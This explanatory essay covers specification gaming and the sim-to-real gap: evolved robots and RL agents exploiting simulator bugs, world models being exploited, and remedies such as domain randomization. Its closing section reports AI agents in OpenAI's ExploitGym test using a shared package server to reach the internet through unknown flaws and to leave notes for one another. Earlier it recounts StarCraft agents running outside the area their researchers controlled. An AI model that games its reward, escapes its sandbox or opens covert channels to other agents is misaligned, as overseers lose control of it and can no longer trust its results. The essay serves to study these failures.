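Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved soft robots made of several materials in a simulator with a fault that Lehman and colleagues describe. To save computing time, the simulator used coarser time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. Robots evolved with only a few cells, and the coarse steps let their lowest cells sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells upward to correct the overlap,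 and the robots used these pushes to vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

A rough calculation shows why a coarse step helped. Suppose the corrective push acts like a spring, releasing energy in proportion to the square of the depth. A cell moving down at 1 metre per second can sink 1 millimetre in a one-millisecond step, but 10 millimetres in a ten-millisecond step, so the longer step gives it a hundred times as much energy on the way out. With a coarse step, the cell gains energy overall because it reaches its full depth before any force acts on it. With very fine steps, the ground would have slowed the cell on its way in and taken the same amount of energy from it.

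The programmers had meant the time step to suit the body, but the search controlled the body and therefore also how accurately the program simulated it. Cheney's team raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the program calculated the time step.

In the video game *NERO*, players train robots that evolve as the game runs. Players put up walls to teach the robots to go round them. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls, because of a little-known collision bug in the commercial game engine.

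Agents trained by reinforcement learning have also exploited simulator errors. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, describes how Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine. The seekers learned to use movable ramps to climb over walls. The hiders then learned to push a ramp into the corner of the play area at the exact angle that made it pass through the wall, out of the seekers' reach.

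### Numbers too large for the computer

In 1997 Robert Feldt set out to evolve software for a runway brake. A landing aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums that hold the cable back. Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, lists the requirements: the aircraft must stop within 335 metres, the force on the cable must not exceed 360 kilonewtons, and the pilot must not undergo more than 2.8 g. The fitness function penalised programs for failing any of these, so a perfect program would score zero.

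Lehman and colleagues report that Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The programs were producing forces so enormous that the number no longer fitted in the memory set aside for it. It rolled over to zero, as a car's odometer does after 99,999. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. (Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow. Standard floating-point numbers overflow to a special "infinity" value and only whole numbers roll over, so some step of the calculation presumably used whole numbers.)

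A hand calculation could have exposed the error. The most energetic landings in Feldt's requirements involve 88.1 million joules. To remove that energy within 335 metres, the brake has to apply an average force of at least 263 kilonewtons, so no software could have produced a gentle stop. A simulator that compared the energy before and after each landing would also have reported a contradiction.

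An exploit can also work in reality by making another program run out of memory. In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's students at the University of Texas competed with programs that played five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One entry was a neural network that could choose extremely distant squares, and it evolved to open with such a move because doing so won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

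### Laws that the simulator lacked

Punch's carbon search, which piled every atom onto one point, went wrong in a different way. The program calculated its formula correctly, but the formula allowed something that nature does not. The Buckingham potential, a standard formula for the energy of two atoms at distance $r$, can fail like this:

$$E(r) = A e^{-Br} - \frac{C}{r^6}.$$

The first term represents repulsion and the second attraction. The repulsion can never exceed $A$, but the attraction grows without limit as $r$ approaches zero, so the formula gives two atoms in the same place an infinitely low energy. Physicists can use it safely if they start with the atoms a realistic distance apart, because the repulsion then forms a barrier that keeps them apart. A search that can put atoms anywhere can place them inside the barrier. Punch's colleagues may have used a different formula, but theirs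 evidently lacked a rule against atoms sharing a position.

The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team replied by asking why the physics model had not ruled this out. The physicists added a rule against superposition, and the team ran the search again. It again returned very low energies, this time by breaking another physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

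Baker's hide-and-seek agents also exploited an error in the simulator's physics. The simulator moved an agent by applying a force directly to it, whether or not it was touching the ground. An agent standing on a box could therefore slide the box across the floor, which a person could not do without pushing against something else. The seekers learned to carry a box to a ramp that the hiders had locked in place, climb onto the box, and ride it to the hiders' shelter. In an early version, the play area had no edge, and the hiders won every game by picking up a wall and running away with it indefinitely. The researchers then enclosed the area and penalised agents for leaving it.

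### Simulators learned from data

Researchers can also train a neural network, called a *world model*, to act as the simulator. The network learns from recordings of an environment to predict what happens next. Its errors tend to occur in situations that were rare or absent in the recordings. These errors don't come from a faulty line of code that someone could correct, and an optimizer can steer towards the situations where they occur.

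*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the classic demonstration, which used a task from the video game *Doom*. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The researchers recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random, and trained one network to compress the images and another to predict how the compressed images would change. They then evolved a small controller by having it play only inside the prediction network, and tested it in the real game.

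In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting. When a fireball did start to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could read the prediction network's internal state, which is rather like letting a player read the game's memory.

Their remedy was to make the predictions more random. A setting called the temperature controls how often the network picks a less likely continuation. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it over 100 real games:

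| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

In the real game, random play scored 210 ± 108 and the best entry on the public leaderboard scored 820 ± 58. The controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures were nearly perfect in the model but no better than random play in the real game. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired whatever the controller did, so the controller had nothing to learn and its near-perfect score didn't come from a clever trick.

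Randomness helped because a trick that depends on one exact sequence of predictions stops working when the sequence varies. But Ha and Schmidhuber had to choose how much randomness to use. If they had relied on scores in the learned model, they would have chosen 0.10, the setting with the worst result in the real game. They could tell that 1.15 was best only by testing in the real game.

Newer world models also make errors that agents can exploit. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes a language model that simulated a text adventure game. When the agent entered the command "dance", the model responded that dancing was impossible but also reported a ten-point increase in the score. This led the agent to try singing next.

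*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) gives the most detailed recent measurements. The game is a battle between two teams of five heroes, who fight over lanes and towers. Kieto trained a world model of the game, trained a policy inside it for 1,400 time steps at a stretch, and then tested the policy in the real game against an opponent supplied with the software. Two training runs reached about 30 wins in 60 real games. Both then fell to between zero and eight wins within four to six policy updates, and did so repeatedly after restarts.

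Nothing measured inside the learned model gave warning of this. Over one such collapse, Kieto compared real wins with the reward, deaths and several other quantities in the simulated games. No correlation was stronger than 0.37 in either direction, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means moving exactly together. In the real game, kills and deaths fell along with wins, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82. The policy was learning to avoid fights because the world model gave too much credit for safe activities and a penalty for dying made fights look even worse.

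The model had seemed accurate because Kieto first checked it on the recordings it was meant to imitate, where it predicted the right number of falling towers. On games played by the final policy, it predicted 1.79 times as many falling towers as actually fell, and its errors for the health of heroes and towers were larger than if it had predicted no change. Kieto then kept retraining the model on the policy's latest real games, which brought that ratio down to 1.16. To measure the effect of retraining, Kieto trained the same starting policy in each version of the model. The policy won 49.0% of real games after training in the original model and 58.2% after training in the retrained one, a difference of 9.2 points (95% interval 3.5 to 14.7).

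With the retrained model and a penalty for straying from the policy that had done best in real games, the final policy won 70.2% of 600 real games from one side of the map. It won none from the other side, but neither did the supplied opponent when it played itself. The model's remaining errors seem to have shaped the policy's play. Heroes in the retrained model died less than half as often as they should, and in real games the policy lost 3.3 heroes for every one it killed. Kieto treats this link as an inference because an earlier policy already played in much the same style. The results also come from only one game and one opponent.

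A theoretical paper, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), asks whether a world model can be imperfect and still safe to optimise in. It calls a model with transition rule $T'$ exploitable, relative to the true rule $T$, if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi),$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. In the storeroom example, $\pi$ could be the cart that drives round the panel and $\pi'$ the one that rams it. The paper proves that if the available policies include every small adjustment to some policy's action probabilities, exploitation is essentially unavoidable. The exceptions are a model that ranks all the policies exactly as reality does, and the trivial case where every policy scores the same. Restricting the search to a finite list of policies does not guarantee safety either.

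These proofs show only that a misranked pair exists. The difference between the two policies might be tiny, or both might be so poor that no search would choose them. The paper therefore also defines a weaker kind of exploitation, with a tolerance for error, and derives a planning horizon within which this kind cannot occur.

Results with short planning horizons are more encouraging. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tests a method that plans a short way ahead in a learned model, acts, then replans from the real situation. When the task was to swing up a jointed pendulum, the predicted rewards stayed close to the actual ones over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper concludes only that the policy "may not exploit the learned model". This was one fairly simple task, but the contrast with Kieto's 1,400 steps makes sense because frequent replanning gives errors less time to accumulate.

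### How often it happens

Nobody knows what share of simulated searches end in an exploit. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on their field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes in what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The accounts are first-hand and come from many separate groups, so they are good evidence that such exploits occur and do not depend on one badly written program. They cannot be used to estimate a rate, because researchers whose simulators caused no trouble had no story to send in. *AI Finds A Way*, with its 26 selected anecdotes, has the same limitation, although it describes surprising behaviour as commonplace.

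Exploits can also go unnoticed if researchers look only at the scores. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about training agents to fight small battles in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. The rewards rose, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the games, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the researchers controlled them. The game's built-in AI, which was fairly competent, then took over and won.

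### Search as a debugger

Lehman and colleagues also see a benefit in these failures, which they call "unintended debugging". A search tries combinations that no human tester would think of, and when one triggers a fault, programmers can correct it before it causes harm elsewhere. In one of their examples, a team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game *Q\*bert* that completed the first level in a particular order, after which the game did not advance to the next level and kept awarding points. The record score rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. People had been playing *Q\*bert* for decades, and even its original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

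Feldt then used evolution for this purpose deliberately. He evolved 400 brake programs, ran each on 10,000 simulated landings and mapped where they failed. Light, fast aircraft tended to exceed the limit on the pilot's deceleration, and many programs that avoided this were worse at stopping heavy aircraft in time, so the two requirements conflicted. No program ever exceeded the limit on the cable, so Feldt thought a weaker, cheaper cable might be enough. He warned that evolved programs might not fail in the same places as programs written by people.

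A search is good at finding simulator errors that raise the score by a large amount. These errors are easier to notice when the result looks absurd, as a flying swimmer or a zero-force landing does. An error that made every creature 5% faster could easily be mistaken for good design.

Errors that make a task harder are less likely to be noticed, since a search avoids them or works around them. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target. A recent change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. Evolution still found a solution, in which the arm slowly turned its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, so that the whole robot swung around. The researchers discovered the fault because the search took five times as long as it had in the old simulator, and without those earlier runs they would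 have had little reason to suspect one.

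## Moving from simulation to real robots

Many robots now learn a skill entirely in simulation and then perform it in the real world without further training. This is the usual way to make a walking controller for legged robots, as Singh notes in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026).

Training on a real robot is too slow for most tasks. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) cites an experiment in which a small wheeled robot took 65 hours to evolve the ability to drive around without collisions. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues, 2018) describes a project in which between 6 and 14 robot arms spent two months making about 800,000 attempts to learn to grasp objects. By contrast, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of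 Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, simulated about 100 million control steps in eight hours on 100 processor cores. One real arm making 25 decisions a second would have needed to run nonstop for 46 days to take as many steps.

The reality gap can still ruin a controller that scored perfectly in simulation. Outright bugs in the simulator are only part of the reason.

### Where the gap comes from

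Contact causes much of the trouble for legged robots. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) explain in *Crossing the Reality Gap* that contact models do not reproduce slipping accurately enough, so any gait that relies on subtle contact with the floor will differ between simulator and robot. Gaits that are often off balance are also hard to simulate, because instability magnifies small errors. For example, if a light half-metre pole standing on end with a weight on top leans by 0.1 degrees and nothing corrects it, the lean grows to about 4 degrees in one second.

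Friction is hard to simulate even for a robot that only pushes objects across a table. Peng and colleagues point out that friction can vary across the surface of a single object, and that the object's path can depend heavily on how the surfaces touch at the start. A simulator that gives the whole object one friction coefficient cannot reproduce this.

Motors take time to respond to a command, and sensor readings are slightly out of date when they arrive. *Protective Policy Transfer* (Yu, Liu and Turk, 2020) describes how an earlier team identified these two delays as important differences between a four-legged robot and its simulation. The team measured the delays and added them to the simulator, and the team's controllers then worked on the real robot. Errors involving soft objects are harder to fix by measurement, because a simulator that treats everything as rigid doesn't represent dents.

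(The term "reality gap" is older than some of the literature suggests. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, credits Koos and colleagues with coining it in 2010, but Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey had used it in the title of *Noise and The Reality Gap* in 1995.)

### Why optimizing in simulation widens the gap

Mouret and colleagues measured the gap between simulation and reality on a small four-legged robot built from a kit. Two numbers determined how its eight motors swung, and fitness was the distance it covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best gait found in simulation covered an average of 1,294 mm in the simulator but only 411 mm on the real robot. The real distances varied widely, with a standard deviation of 425 mm.

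With only two numbers to set, the researchers could map the whole search space, using 5,500 trials on the real robot and 5,500 in the simulator. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one that mattered. Gaits in one corner of the map did very well in simulation but very badly on the floor. Elsewhere, many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both, about as far as hand-tuned gaits. The simulator was therefore accurate for many good gaits, but nothing restricted the search to them.

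A search overrates its winner even if the simulator's errors are fair, in the sense that they are as likely to hurt a policy as to help it. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the effect *simulation optimization bias*. Let $\theta$ stand for a policy's settings and $\xi$ for one version of the physics, such as a particular set of masses and friction coefficients. $J(\theta, \xi)$ is the reward the policy can expect under that physics. The designer draws $n$ versions at random and scores each policy by its average:

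$$\hat{J}_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta, \xi_i).$$

The bias is

$$b = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Bigl[\max_{\theta} \hat{J}_n(\theta)\Bigr] - \max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\bigl[J(\theta, \xi)\bigr] \;\geq\; 0.$$

The left-hand term is the winning policy's score in the designer's simulators, averaged over all the sets of simulators the designer might have drawn. The right-hand term is the highest average score any policy could achieve over every possible version of the physics. The bias cannot be negative, because in any set of simulators the winner scores at least as well as the policy that is best overall.

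Suppose every policy in a collection would score 50 on a real robot. Each simulator's score for each policy has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The designer picks the policy with the highest simulated score.

| Policies compared | Winner's expected score, one simulator | Winner's expected score, average of 25 simulators | Real score |
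|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50 |
| 2 | 55.6 | 51.1 | 50 |
| 10 | 65.4 | 53.1 | 50 |
| 100 | 75.1 | 55.0 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 82.4 | 56.5 | 50 |

Comparing more policies makes the winner look better without improving it. Averaging over 25 simulators cuts the bias to a fifth.

In the table the designer loses nothing, since all the policies are equally good. The designer can lose performance when some behaviours are harder to simulate than others. Suppose a slow walk covers 60 cm on the floor and the simulator always gets it right, while a bounding gait covers 50 cm on the floor and the simulator is equally likely to report 70 or 30. Bounding then wins half the time, with a score of 70. On average, the winning gait covers 65 cm in the simulator and 55 cm on the floor. Measured against the 60 cm that the better gait covers, the bias is 5 cm, and the designer loses another 5 cm by building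 the worse gait half the time. Poorly simulated gaits win more often than their real performance justifies because their simulated scores vary more.

The formula treats the real robot as one more draw from the same range of simulators. If all 25 simulators leave out the same twisting cable, they share an error that averaging cannot reduce. The bias can then be close to zero even though the real robot fails.

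### Making unreliable features too noisy to use

Jakobi started from the fact that simulators include only some features of the world and model even those slightly inaccurately. He concluded that a controller will work on the real robot if it depends only on features that the designer deliberately modelled, and if it can tolerate the errors in them. He called these features the *base set*, and he used *implementation aspects* for everything else in the simulator, which is there only to complete the virtual world.

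In a *minimal simulation*, the designer varies the implementation aspects at random between trials. A controller that relies on one of them will succeed in some trials and fail in others, and only controllers that succeed reliably get the highest fitness score. The designer also varies the base set, but by a smaller amount, so that controllers learn to cope with inaccuracy. If the base set varies too much, nothing evolves.

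This would have prevented the delivery cart from relying on driving through a panel between two collision checks. A programmer who did not trust the collision routine could make the result of hitting the panel random, so that the cart sometimes passed through and sometimes stopped. If ramming the panel worked half the time, it would succeed in all ten trials of a test only about once in a thousand tests, whereas driving round the end would work every time.

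Jakobi's *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998) applies the method to a robot about 30 cm long with eight legs and sixteen motors. An accurate simulation would have to predict what happens when legs clash, or when the belly drags and four legs push against the other four. Jakobi left this out because none of it happens when the robot walks properly. His simulator calculated the speed of each side of the robot by adding up the movements of its legs, giving a leg less weight the higher it was. Even a leg in mid-air contributed a little, which is physically unrealistic, but the best strategy was still to lift any leg that was moving the wrong way, as it is on a real floor. The fitness test checked four behaviours separately: walking forwards, turning away from an object on the left, turning away from one on the right, and backing off after a bump. Jakobi reports that the evolved controllers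 transferred perfectly.

The method depends on the designer knowing what to make noisy. Mouret and colleagues object that Jakobi gave no general procedure for choosing the features or the amount of noise, so each new task can take a lot of trial and error. They give walking robots as a case where the right noise is hard to guess, although Jakobi's own robot walked. Jakobi acknowledges that the choice of base set also limits which strategies can evolve. A minimal simulation of the storeroom would produce a cart that reliably drives round the panel, but never the cart that opens the door.

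### Learning where the simulator can be trusted

Mouret and colleagues proposed using a few real trials to learn which simulated behaviours will carry over to the real robot. Their *transferability function* takes a description of a simulated behaviour and returns a score for how closely the real robot would match it. They argue that this function is easier to learn than the robot's real performance, because a simple rule, such as distrusting very rapid gaits, may be enough to identify where the simulator is inaccurate. Predicting performance from scratch would require learning the laws of motion from a handful of trials.

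In their experiment, a population of 40 gaits evolved for 200 generations. The program described each gait by three simulated quantities: the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading. Every 20 generations, the researchers ran the gait that differed most from the others on the real robot and compared its path with the simulated one. For untested gaits, the program estimated transferability by averaging the results of the real trials, giving more weight to similar gaits. Selection favoured both long simulated distance and high estimated transferability. At the end, the researchers took the fastest gait whose transferability was above a threshold they had chosen.

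The method used about ten real trials per run. The resulting gaits covered similar distances in simulation and in reality. On the real robot, they went further than gaits from any alternative the researchers tried, including evolving directly on the robot with 20 trials and adjusting the best simulated gait with ten further optimization steps on the robot. The method did not find the best gait in simulation or in reality. The maximum distance was about 1,500 mm in both, and the search gave up some distance to stay where the simulator was accurate.

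Mouret and colleagues describe the problem as simple, with two numbers to set and many good solutions, so ten trials would probably not be enough for a more complicated robot. The method also penalises any disagreement between simulator and robot, even when the robot does better than predicted. A cart that opened the door would get a low score in simulation, where it stops at the panel, and a low transferability score if it were tested on the real floor. The experimenter would see the door open only if that cart were among the ten tested.

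### Randomizing the physics

Domain randomization varies a simulator's parameters during training so that the resulting policy does not depend on any one setting. Peng and colleagues used it in 2017 to train a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. At the start of each simulated attempt, their program drew a new set of physical parameters $\mu$ from a distribution $\rho_\mu$, and the policy $\pi$ learned to maximise its average reward over all of them:

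$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho_\mu}\Bigl[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid \pi, \mu)}\Bigl[\textstyle\sum_t r_t\Bigr]\Bigr],$$

where $\tau$ is the sequence of events in one attempt and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. There were 95 parameters. Each part of the arm could have between a quarter and four times its normal mass, and the puck's friction coefficient ranged from 0.1 to 5. The height of the table varied too, as did the time between actions and the noise in the sensors.

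The policy was a neural network with a memory. It was not told the parameters, but it could infer something about them from how the arm and puck had responded so far. The researchers also trained networks with no memory, and networks for which some parameters stayed fixed. They then tested them on the real arm:

| Policy | Real success rate | Real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, everything randomized | 0.89 ± 0.06 | 28 |
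| Memory, fixed arm masses | 0.64 ± 0.10 | 22 |
| Memory, fixed puck friction | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 27 |
| Memory, fixed time between actions | 0.29 ± 0.11 | 17 |
| Memory, no sensor noise | 0.25 ± 0.12 | 12 |
| No memory, everything randomized | 0.67 ± 0.14 | 12 |
| No memory, nothing randomized | 0.00 | 10 |

The policy trained without any randomization also had no memory, so it should be compared with the randomized policy that had no memory. The randomized policy scored 0.67 and the other scored zero, which is still a large effect. Randomizing timing and sensor noise seems to have mattered more than randomizing the masses, although the samples are small.

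Muratore and colleagues found much the same on two other machines, a plate that keeps a ball centred and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained on a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real equipment they failed all ten trials with the pole and 38 of 40 with the ball. Policies trained on randomized simulators worked in most cases.

Their paper also gives a rule for deciding how many random simulators are enough. The program trains a candidate policy on one set of simulators, then trains several copies of it further, each on a fresh set. If a copy does much better than the candidate on the copy's own simulators, the candidate was fitted too closely to its original set, and the program starts again with more simulators. Training stops when the candidate's estimated shortfall is reliably below a chosen limit. The rule needs no trials on a real robot, but its guarantee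 covers only a robot whose physics comes from the same distribution as the simulators.

Domain randomization is now routine and has contributed to robots that walk and robotic hands that turn a cube in their fingers, but it is not always sufficient. Yu and colleagues randomized friction, mass and other properties for four simulated robots, then moved the policies to simulated environments that differed in other ways. Randomization alone did not achieve successful transfer, so they added a second policy solely to keep the robot from falling. This policy controls the robot at first, and control gradually shifts to the task policy. The procedure allows at most two unsafe trials in the new environment.

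### A soft box in a rigid simulator

Randomization varies only the parameters that a simulator already has, so it cannot add a mechanism that the programmer left out.

A two-armed robot that turns over a large cardboard box shows the limit in practice. In *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning*, Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026) started from one human demonstration recorded in simulation. Their program generated thousands of variations in which the robot strayed from the demonstrated movement and recovered, and a policy learned to imitate them from depth images. The simulated box varied in weight (0.5 to 3 kg), friction coefficient (0.8 to 1.2), starting position and angle, but it was always perfectly rigid.

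The policies went straight from simulation to the real robot, which attempted each of four tasks 40 times. In the fastest task, the robot flips the box in under half a second. It succeeded in 82% of real attempts, compared with 35% for a policy whose training data varied only the starting positions. The two policies had scored 93% and 38% in simulation.

The most common failure in all four tasks was the object slipping. Dai and colleagues attribute this mainly to friction and soft contact. Real cardboard compresses where the robot presses it, and its edges become rounded. This lowers the effective friction and changes the direction in which the surface pushes back.

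A wider range of friction coefficients might have prepared the policy for some of the slipping. Peng's range was far wider, and his policy succeeded in 91% of attempts even when the researchers stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the real puck. The simulator did not include the packet, but its effect on the puck was apparently close enough to a change in friction. A policy can therefore handle something missing from the simulator if its effects resemble something the policy has trained on. Changing the friction of a rigid box, however, does not simulate rounded edges or a tilted surface.

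The explanation for the slipping is plausible, but Dai and colleagues did not test it by repeating the task with a hard box of the same size. One of the four tasks involved passing a bar, and slipping was the main failure there too, so the softness of the box is unlikely to explain all of the slipping.

### Checking whether a simulator ranks policies correctly

A simulator can help a designer choose between policies without predicting exact success rates, as long as better policies get better scores. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built a set of simulated test environments called SIMPLER on this principle in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. SIMPLER reverses the usual direction, because the policies have learned from real data and the simulator only tests them.

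The researchers replayed the real robot's recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until its hand followed nearly the same path as the real one. To match the real camera images, they placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated scene and covered simulated objects with textures from real images.

They compared simulated and real success with two measures. The Pearson correlation is 1 when the results lie on a rising straight line. It can be low for a simulator that ranks every policy correctly but not in a straight line, and it can change a lot by chance when the policies are about equally good. Li and colleagues therefore added the *mean maximum rank violation*. For $N$ policies with real success rates $R_i$ and simulated rates $R_{S,i}$, it is

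$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\, \max_{j}\; \lvert R_i - R_j \rvert \cdot \mathbf{1}\bigl[(R_{S,i} < R_{S,j}) \neq (R_i < R_j)\bigr].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. Mistakes count for more when the real difference between policies is large. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 50% and 45% of the time on the real robot. A simulator that swaps only the last two gets (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.03. One that rates the worst policy above both of the others gets (0.35 + 0.05 + 0.35)/3 = 0.25.

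Over about 1,500 test episodes with two types of robot, Li and colleagues found a strong correlation between simulated and real performance. They present SIMPLER as a supplement to real tests. The policies they tested had not trained in the simulator, so they could not have learned to exploit its errors. The correlation might not hold if a search used the SIMPLER score as its objective. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* describes a similar correlation coefficient for agents that did learn in simulation. A value near 0 indicates that the agent exploited the simulator.

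### More accurate simulators, worse policies

Researchers also judge simulators by how well they predict a robot's next movements. Singh tested this in November 2026 on the Robotic World Model, a neural network trained to simulate the four-legged robot ANYmal D. It predicts the robot's state a fiftieth of a second ahead, and policies train on 100 predicted steps at a time. The model's developers have transferred policies from a later version to hardware.

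Singh took the published network and trained it a little further on data from a different physics model of the robot. This produced 18 slightly different simulators, and Singh trained two or three policies in each. Singh then ran the policies in the physics model and scored them on how well they followed commands to walk and turn. The developers' own policy scored 0.942, and a robot standing still would score 0.069. A simulator counted as a failure if most of the policies trained in it scored below 0.15.

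All 18 simulators predicted the robot's movements more accurately than the original network, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them failed, including the three with the lowest error at each distance. At the original learning rate, 20 small updates to the network were enough to stop it from producing policies that walked.

Singh does not know why, but some of the project's earlier simulators offer a clue. Singh had trained them on recordings that contained no falls. Policies almost never fell in these simulators, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in the physics model. They had also moved 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as the developers' policy did. As with Kieto's world model, errors measured on recordings did not show how the network would behave in the situations the policies reached.

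Prediction error was of some use in a separate comparison of the original network with eight compressed copies, where the three simulators that produced walking policies also had the three lowest errors. Compression had made some of the other copies very inaccurate. Singh had specified the main tests in advance, on whether prediction error or other checks rank simulators by their policies, and all of them were inconclusive.

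Singh got better results from another check, which was to run the developers' policy, already known to walk, inside each simulator. Two measures taken from these runs ranked the original network and its 18 variants in nearly the same order as their policies' walking scores, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.79. However, the measures may reflect only how much each variant differed from the original network. A team working on its first simulator would also have no trusted policy to run.

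The study has one author, involved no hardware, and has not been replicated. Singh's hand-built physics model is also inexact, although the developers' policy fell in only one of 80 episodes there. When Singh replayed recorded commands in the model, its predictions after two seconds were further from the recorded movements than a forecast that the robot would not move. Some policies that fell over in the model might have walked on a real ANYmal.

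## Test environments for AI agents

Even a program that only sorts numbers or plays a board game may be able to reach the computer's storage, memory, clock and network connection, which a tester may not think of as part of the test. The evolved program that deleted the files of correct answers used the harness's storage, and the five-in-a-row player of 1997 won by exhausting its opponents' memory. Neither result came from an error in a simulator, since the files were actually deleted and the opponents actually crashed.

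Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case. A team using GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolution, limited the processor time each candidate program could use so that none could run forever. Evolution produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time and so never reached the limit. The team had assumed that any long-running program must be computing something.

A harness can also leak information. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted neural networks to learn, during their lifetimes, which objects were safe to eat. The experiment happened to strictly alternate food and poison. The evolved networks ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating. Randomizing the order solved the problem.

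Charles Ofria was studying self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and eliminated any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while, then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria changed the inputs to match those of the normal environment. The programs then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, which gave a fast mutant a chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the normal environment and removing any program that outpaced its ancestors.

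All these programs found their openings by random variation. An AI agent (a language model that can run commands and use software tools over many steps) can look for openings deliberately, and its training data probably included a good deal about servers and tests. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue that anyone who tests an agent's skill at breaking into software must expect it to attack the test's own infrastructure, which may be easier than the task, so the environment has to be more secure than the target. They distinguish *inner protections*, the agent's own trained restraint, from *outer protections*, such as isolation and keeping the answers on a separate system. They say most current benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections. In 2026 OpenAI ran a large test that relied on outer protections.

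### A server for installing software

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each one gives the agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from pursuing dangerous cyber activity. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet connection, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with each other.

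The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI provided a package server that fetched ready-made software from public collections and kept copies. The server, which ran a commercial product called Artifactory, had internet access so that the agents would not need it.

Agents could also store files on the Artifactory server. They all used the same login, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) points out that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate. (METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.) An agent that looked for a package could see traces of what other agents had been fetching, and could leave a file for them to find. Agents could do this without a break-in, but they needed one to get online, because the server was supposed to fetch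 only packages. Flaws unknown at the time let them send other requests through it.

The two overlooked channels therefore needed different fixes. The server's maker can patch a flaw once somebody reports it. But storing files and listing them for users are intended functions of the server, so a security patch would not have stopped the agents from exchanging messages that way. OpenAI would have had to notice that agents could use shared storage to leave each other messages.

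### From a missing file to a message board

OpenAI's records show agents writing a file to the package server during training as early as 20 April, well before the ExploitGym run that made the news. On 8 May, a training task required an agent to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to get online through the package server, failed, and left a file there in the process.

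On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database file that was missing from its environment. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day, other agents were finding notes like this and adding their own.

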